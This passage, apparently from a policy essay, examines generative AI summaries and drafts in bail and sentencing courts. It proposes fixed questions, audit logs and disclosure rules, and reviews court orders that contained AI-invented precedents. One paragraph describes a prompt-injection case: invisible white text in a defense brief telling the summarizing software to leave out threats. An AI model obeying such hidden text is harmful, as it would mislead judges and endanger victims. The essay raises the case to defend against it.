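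One remedy is to make the software answer fixed questions. For a bail hearing, these might cover threats, injuries, no-contact orders, pending charges, the reasons for any missed court dates, and the defendant's job and dependents. Each answer would be a quotation with a page number, or "none found". A prosecutor can contradict "Threats: none found", but she has no statement to correct if a summary never mentions threats. The questions can still miss something important, because nobody can list every fact that might matter.

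The court should therefore also give the summary to both lawyers. The prosecutor would notice a missing threat, and the defense lawyer would notice a missing hospital stay. Law clerks have always written memos that the parties never see, but a judge can ask a clerk why he left something out. A language model's answer to that question would be more generated text, which may not describe what actually happened. A factual summary is also more like a risk report than private advice. Legal research and draft orders are closer to a clerk's work, so the court could log those under seal.

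### What takes the place of an override

Before opening a draft, the judge should write down the facts she considers decisive. In the windshield case, she could write one line, "Threatening text the day after a deputy served the no-contact order." She will then notice if the draft doesn't mention the text message. She should take these facts from the file or the hearing, because notes based on a summary would repeat its omissions. The experiments with Chinese judges described earlier give this step some support, since writing reasons first reduced bias in those experiments.

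She should then check the decisive facts against their sources. This is quicker if the software links each statement to a page in the source. CEPEJ recommends that systems identify the source of every statement they generate.

Finally, the software should save a marked comparison of the AI draft and the signed order. This is what a reviewer might see:

| AI draft | Signed order | What the reviewer learns |
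|---|---|---|
| "He has obeyed the no-contact order." | "He broke the no-contact order within a day." | The judge corrected a fact |
| "Release without supervision is enough." | "GPS monitoring is necessary." | The judge changed the outcome |
| "The Court finds" | "I find" | The judge changed the style |
| "He has no criminal record." | No change | She may or may not have checked |

The amount a judge edits a draft is as poor a measure of oversight as the concurrence rate. A judge might rewrite a tenth of the words without checking any facts, or reverse the order by adding only the word "not". The reviewer should look for changes to facts and outcomes, then check the unchanged factual sentences against the file.

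CEPEJ says that judges should not have to justify departing from AI proposals, and that courts should remove any mechanism that pressures them to do so. This conflicts with requiring reasons for an override, but it is sensible for drafts. Nobody needs to know why a judge changed the wording of a draft, and having to explain each change would encourage her to leave it alone. She should still have to justify detaining someone, whatever the software wrote.

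There is much less evidence on whether these steps work than there is on risk scores. In the experiments described earlier, people could accept or reject short pieces of advice, such as a rating of guilt, but a reader cannot reject something that a generated text leaves out. CEPEJ's warning against designing models to be persuasive cites a randomized trial of language models in conversation, not a study of judges. Learned Hand says that it tests its tool for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May 2026.

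A court could run its own experiment with an old file like the one in the windshield case. It would randomly give judges the file alone, the file with a complete summary, or the file with a summary that omits the threat, all with the same time limit. Researchers would count how many judges mentioned the threat in their reasons. With 100 judges in each group, they would probably detect a drop from 80 to 60 percent in the share who mentioned it.

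### What the audit trail must add

The log described earlier would need several more entries for a generative tool. Here they are for the windshield case, with invented details:

| What to save | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User | Law clerk 3, Wednesday, 8:40 | Who used the tool, and did the judge know? |
| Prompt, with the supplier's standing instructions | "Summarize for a bail hearing in 40 words" | Did the request cause the omission? |
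| Documents supplied | Officer's statement, without the attached screenshot | Did the software ever receive the threat? |
| Model version and settings | Version 3.1, web search off | Did an update change the results? |
| Every output | Three summaries; the clerk sent the judge the third | Did someone choose a convenient version? |
| Edits | AI draft and signed order, with changes marked | What did the judge correct? |

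The threat was in a screenshot attached to the officer's statement, and the list of documents shows whether the clerk uploaded it. If the clerk uploaded only the statement, a better model would have made the same omission, and the court needs to change how staff upload files. If the clerk uploaded the screenshot too, the problem is the prompt or the tool.

The court should keep the original files as well as the text that the software extracted from them. CEPEJ warns that someone could hide instructions to an AI system in a document, for example in invisible text. A defense brief might contain a line of white text on a white background telling the software to leave out any threats. The printed page would look normal, but an expert could find the line in the original file.

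The court should seal the prompts and drafts, as it would seal a judge's questions to a scoring tool. The parties would get the factual summary and a list of the documents it is based on.

### Why the same prompt can produce a different summary

Anyone who adds up the PSA points twice should get the same total. A language model builds its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Suppose the summary has reached "His contact with her was", and the model gives "limited" a 45 percent chance, "repeated" 35 percent and "threatening" 20 percent. Two runs would choose the same word with this probability:

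0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365

With five independent choices like this one, the chance that both runs match on all five is 0.365⁵, or about 0.6 percent. In a real summary the choices aren't independent, because each word affects the probabilities of those that follow, so one early difference can change the rest of the text.

An operator can set the software to always pick the most likely next piece of text. This makes the output more stable but doesn't guarantee that a second run will match the first. When two pieces are almost equally likely, small differences in how the computer rounds numbers may decide which one it picks. Those differences can depend on what other requests the machine is handling. The supplier may also have changed the model or its standing instructions between runs, or withdrawn the old version.

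The same prompt can produce different text each time, so an auditor who reruns it a year later can't establish what the judge read. The log must therefore contain the output itself. Rerunning the prompt is still a useful test if the old version of the tool is available. For example, if the judge's summary omitted a threat and 60 of 100 new summaries do too, the tool or the prompt has a serious fault. If only one does, the judge was unlucky, though a busy court would still see that error regularly.

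### Court orders with AI errors

Two US federal judges withdrew orders after litigants pointed out mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programs in public schools. His law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, which referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). In New Jersey, an intern working for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the judge's order contained invented quotations from cases. The intern was not authorized to use ChatGPT, according to TribLive, so a log of the court's approved tools would not have recorded that use.

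Wingate replaced his order and at first blamed "clerical errors". The original stayed on the public docket only because Mississippi's attorney general attached a copy to her filing, according to The Washington Times (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to restore their original orders to the docket. An append-only docket, like the log described earlier, would have kept them there.

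The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes how both judges changed their procedures. Wingate now requires an independent second review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Neals adopted multi-level review and banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 31, 2025, is more permissive. It allows staff to experiment with AI and suggests that they consider disclosing its use.

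Attaching the cited cases is a good way to expose invented precedents, but it would not reveal a missing fact. For a bail order, the equivalent would be to attach the page that supports each decisive fact and have the second reviewer read the file before reading the draft.

In August 2025, a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, relied on four nonexistent precedents in a land dispute. She explained that an AI tool had generated them and that she had used them in good faith, according to *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Amount to Misconduct, Not Mere Error* (Kanoi, 2026). The state's High Court accepted her explanation and let the order stand on its merits. The Supreme Court of India took up the case in February 2026 and wrote in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Another Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Another* (2026) that its concern was the process of adjudication rather than the result. In July it set aside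 tribunal rulings that relied on invented precedents, according to *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents* (OECD, 2026). *Supreme Court* (SCC Online) reports a holding that such reliance makes a decision void.

The two Indian courts disagreed about whether an AI error matters if the result is right, a question that also arose in the Loomis case. The Indian Supreme Court's approach is better for a detained person, who would otherwise have to show that the error changed the outcome. But if any AI error can void an order, judges and clerks have a reason to hide their use of AI, so the rule needs a reliable log of that use.

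None of these orders concerned bail or sentencing. All of them contained invented material, which the opposing side can discover by looking up a case or noticing the name of someone not involved in the case. In August 2025, a global database of AI errors in legal cases listed nearly 250 cases, only four of which involved judges' rulings. These counts can't show how often judges have relied on incomplete summaries, because readers can rarely detect such errors from the order itself.

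### Can the line between support and decision hold?

Three recent sets of rules try to let AI support judges while keeping the decision human. In October 2026, the judges of England and Wales announced that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission proposed a ban on AI for judicial decision-making, with an exemption for supportive uses, in its *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Victoria, the state's highest court, adopted a version of this proposal limited to generative AI in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers*. The table compares these rules with CEPEJ's non-binding guidelines.

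| | England and Wales | CEPEJ | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI may not do | Determine outcomes, or displace a judge's reasoning, discretion or assessment of evidence | Decide, reason or assess evidence in the judge's place | Judicial decision-making |
| Summaries | In pilots | Allowed if the judge verifies them | Allowed, but not as a substitute for the evidence |
| Must the judge tell the parties? | Not generally | Yes, including which parts of the decision AI assisted | The commission recommends a public list of tools, not disclosure in each case |

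Scottish Legal News' *England* reports the English prohibitions and pilots, and adds that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI material she uses.

These rules are hard to apply to summaries, because choosing which evidence to include is part of assessing it. Reducing the officer's statement to "one later text message", for example, amounts to judging the threat unimportant. New South Wales bars judges from using generative AI to analyze evidence before giving reasons, or even to proofread judgments. The same summary could therefore count as support in Victoria but be forbidden in New South Wales. The Victorian Law Reform Commission acknowledges that the distinction can be difficult to draw.

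CEPEJ's guidelines limit generative AI to technical support in cases where someone could lose their liberty, but they also call for explanations of AI "recommendations affecting liberty" and for systems that promote alternatives to imprisonment. A tool designed to favor release goes beyond technical support, even if it may be good policy.

The Victorian court's condition that a summary can't replace the evidence is more useful than a rule based on what the software is called, because it governs what the judge does. It should work in a two-week trial, where the judge hears the witnesses and uses the summary to find things in the evidence. In a five-minute bail hearing, she may not have time to read the file, and the summary then replaces the evidence despite the condition. If a court can't give its judges time to read the file, it should not describe the summaries as merely supporting their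 decisions.

Disclosure rules don't always require a judge to tell a defendant about AI-written text. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* proposes notifying people when AI "materially" influences a decision that significantly affects their rights. It doesn't recommend disclosing supportive uses in each case, so a defendant may hear about an AI summary only if the judge thinks it influenced her decision. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only for documents written entirely by generative AI, so a judge who rewrote one sentence of an AI draft could use the rest without disclosing it.

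The Supreme Court of Victoria told the commission that it would not support restricting or disclosing the use of AI to assist with decisions. It argued that a court's reasons stand on their own and that an appeal can correct errors in them. This is a fair argument for a long judgment, but a bail order may have only a few lines of reasons. An appeal judge could not tell from those lines that the first judge never learned of the hospital stay.

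Whether a tool's output is relevant to the outcome is a better test than whether the tool "decides". This test would cover most summaries, and perhaps even a search tool, so the safeguards should depend on how much the software selects and writes. For an index with one line for every document, a quick count is enough to show that none is missing, but a summary needs fixed questions and a check by both lawyers. In bail and sentencing cases, the court should allow an AI draft only after the judge has recorded her decision and the facts behind it. The log would show if a clerk had asked for the draft before that.
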